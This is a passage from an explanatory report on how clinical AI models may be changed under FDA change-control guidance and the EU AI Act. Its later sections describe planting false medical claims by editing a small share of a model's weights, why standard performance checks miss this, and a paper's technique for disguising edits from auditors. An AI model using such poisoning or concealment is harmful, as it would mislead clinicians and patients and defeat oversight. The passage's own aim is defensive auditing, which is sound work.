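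A plan has three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The current version of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure. Plans are optional, as officials explained in a webinar on the 2024 text (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use them, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

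A clinician's edit could probably fall within a plan if the manufacturer had described that kind of edit in advance. The FDA's 2024 text covers manual as well as automatic changes, and changes for a single site as well as for every device. It also allows for changing "only a certain set of coefficients". In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to suit patients with a particular condition, and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. A plan might similarly let dermatologists propose a lower weight for ulceration within stated limits, and the manufacturer would then test and install the change.

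A general permission to edit would almost certainly not qualify. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, while the team in Münster didn't know which curves they would remove until they saw them. The manufacturer also has to make each change under its own quality system, so a doctor couldn't redraw a curve on the ward and use it for the next patient. The examples in the 2024 text all involve retraining or new equipment, and none involves a weight adjusted by hand.

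Manufacturers also have to follow the protocol exactly. In another version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes the planned change but has to use a different method of determining the correct answers, so it needs a new application. If a plan requires three clinicians to agree on an edit, one clinician presumably can't approve it alone. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell. Changes too small to need authorization are outside the plan, and the manufacturer only has to document them.

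The guidance is not binding and is written for manufacturers, so it is poorly suited to a model that a hospital builds for its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks such models should not be treated as commercial devices or left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

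Regulators are still developing rules for language models. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor them (FDA, 2026). It plans to draft guidance on the subject by the end of September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Overriding and changing under the EU AI Act

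Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or stop it. Hospitals and other organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

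A concept slider could let a dermatologist intervene in a single case. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a provider to let her change the model for later patients. The provider can lock the model and still comply, as long as the dermatologist can reject its answers and stop it.

Anyone who changes a model must check whether the change is a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. Article 3 defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider's initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the modified system needs a new assessment.

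Suppose the dermatologist's hospital, rather than the provider, lowers the weight the model gives to ulceration. The change is not substantial if the provider's assessment already covered adjustments of that size. Otherwise, it is substantial if it affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate than the Act requires. A small edit might well not be substantial, but the hospital would need test results to show this. Using a model intended for dermatologists to advise patients at home would more clearly be a substantial change, because it changes the model's purpose.

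These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the areas the Act lists, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, 2026). The European Commission has yet to issue guidelines on some of the requirements, including risk and quality management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). In the meantime, the EU's existing medical device law still governs changes to medical devices.

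### False facts planted on purpose

The checks so far assume that everyone who edits a model means well. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that altering about 1.1% of a model's weights can plant false medical claims. They tested 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the altered models became more likely to give the false answers, even when the researchers reworded the questions.

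A standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text did not change, so someone who checked only general performance would have noticed nothing. This is to be expected, because one planted falsehood lowers the score on a 1,000-question exam by at most 0.1 percentage points. Some of the success scores came from checking predicted words against the planted answer, which Yang and colleagues showed to be a lenient test for ordinary edits. But the models' longer free-text answers also moved towards the false claims. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

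Han and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A hospital can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights file, and compare it with the developer's published hash. It can keep an unalterable record of updates, require each update to pass automated medical tests, and ask several clinicians to approve it. These safeguards have had little large-scale testing. A hash can't distinguish a harmful edit from an approved one, so the hospital has to record a new hash after every approved change.

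If nobody kept the original model, investigators can still learn something from the edited weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained software on 600 known edits, then used it to identify the new answer that an unfamiliar edit had inserted. They also tried to restore the original answer by removing the most prominent patterns from the edited weights. Each model contained a single ROME edit to a general-knowledge fact.

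| Model | Inserted answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 91.2% | 62.9% |

Even in the worst case, the software identified the inserted answer more than nine times out of ten, which would help a reviewer know where to look. Restoring the old answer was harder, especially in the newer models. The last column also overstates what an investigator could expect, because it shows the best of 15 settings for each model, and someone without the original wouldn't know which setting to choose. Keeping a copy of the original model avoids the need to reconstruct the old answer.

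*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) reports that changes to a model's weights can reveal the data that someone meant to edit. Regulators could use this to check that an update makes only the corrections its developer claims, and the paper suggests making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. But if a hospital edits a model to remove a patient's details, an attacker who obtains the update might recover those details from it. The paper also offers a way to disguise edits, which could protect the patient but might hide a malicious change from an auditor. A hospital that disguises its edits would have to give auditors the original model and the record of edits in confidence.
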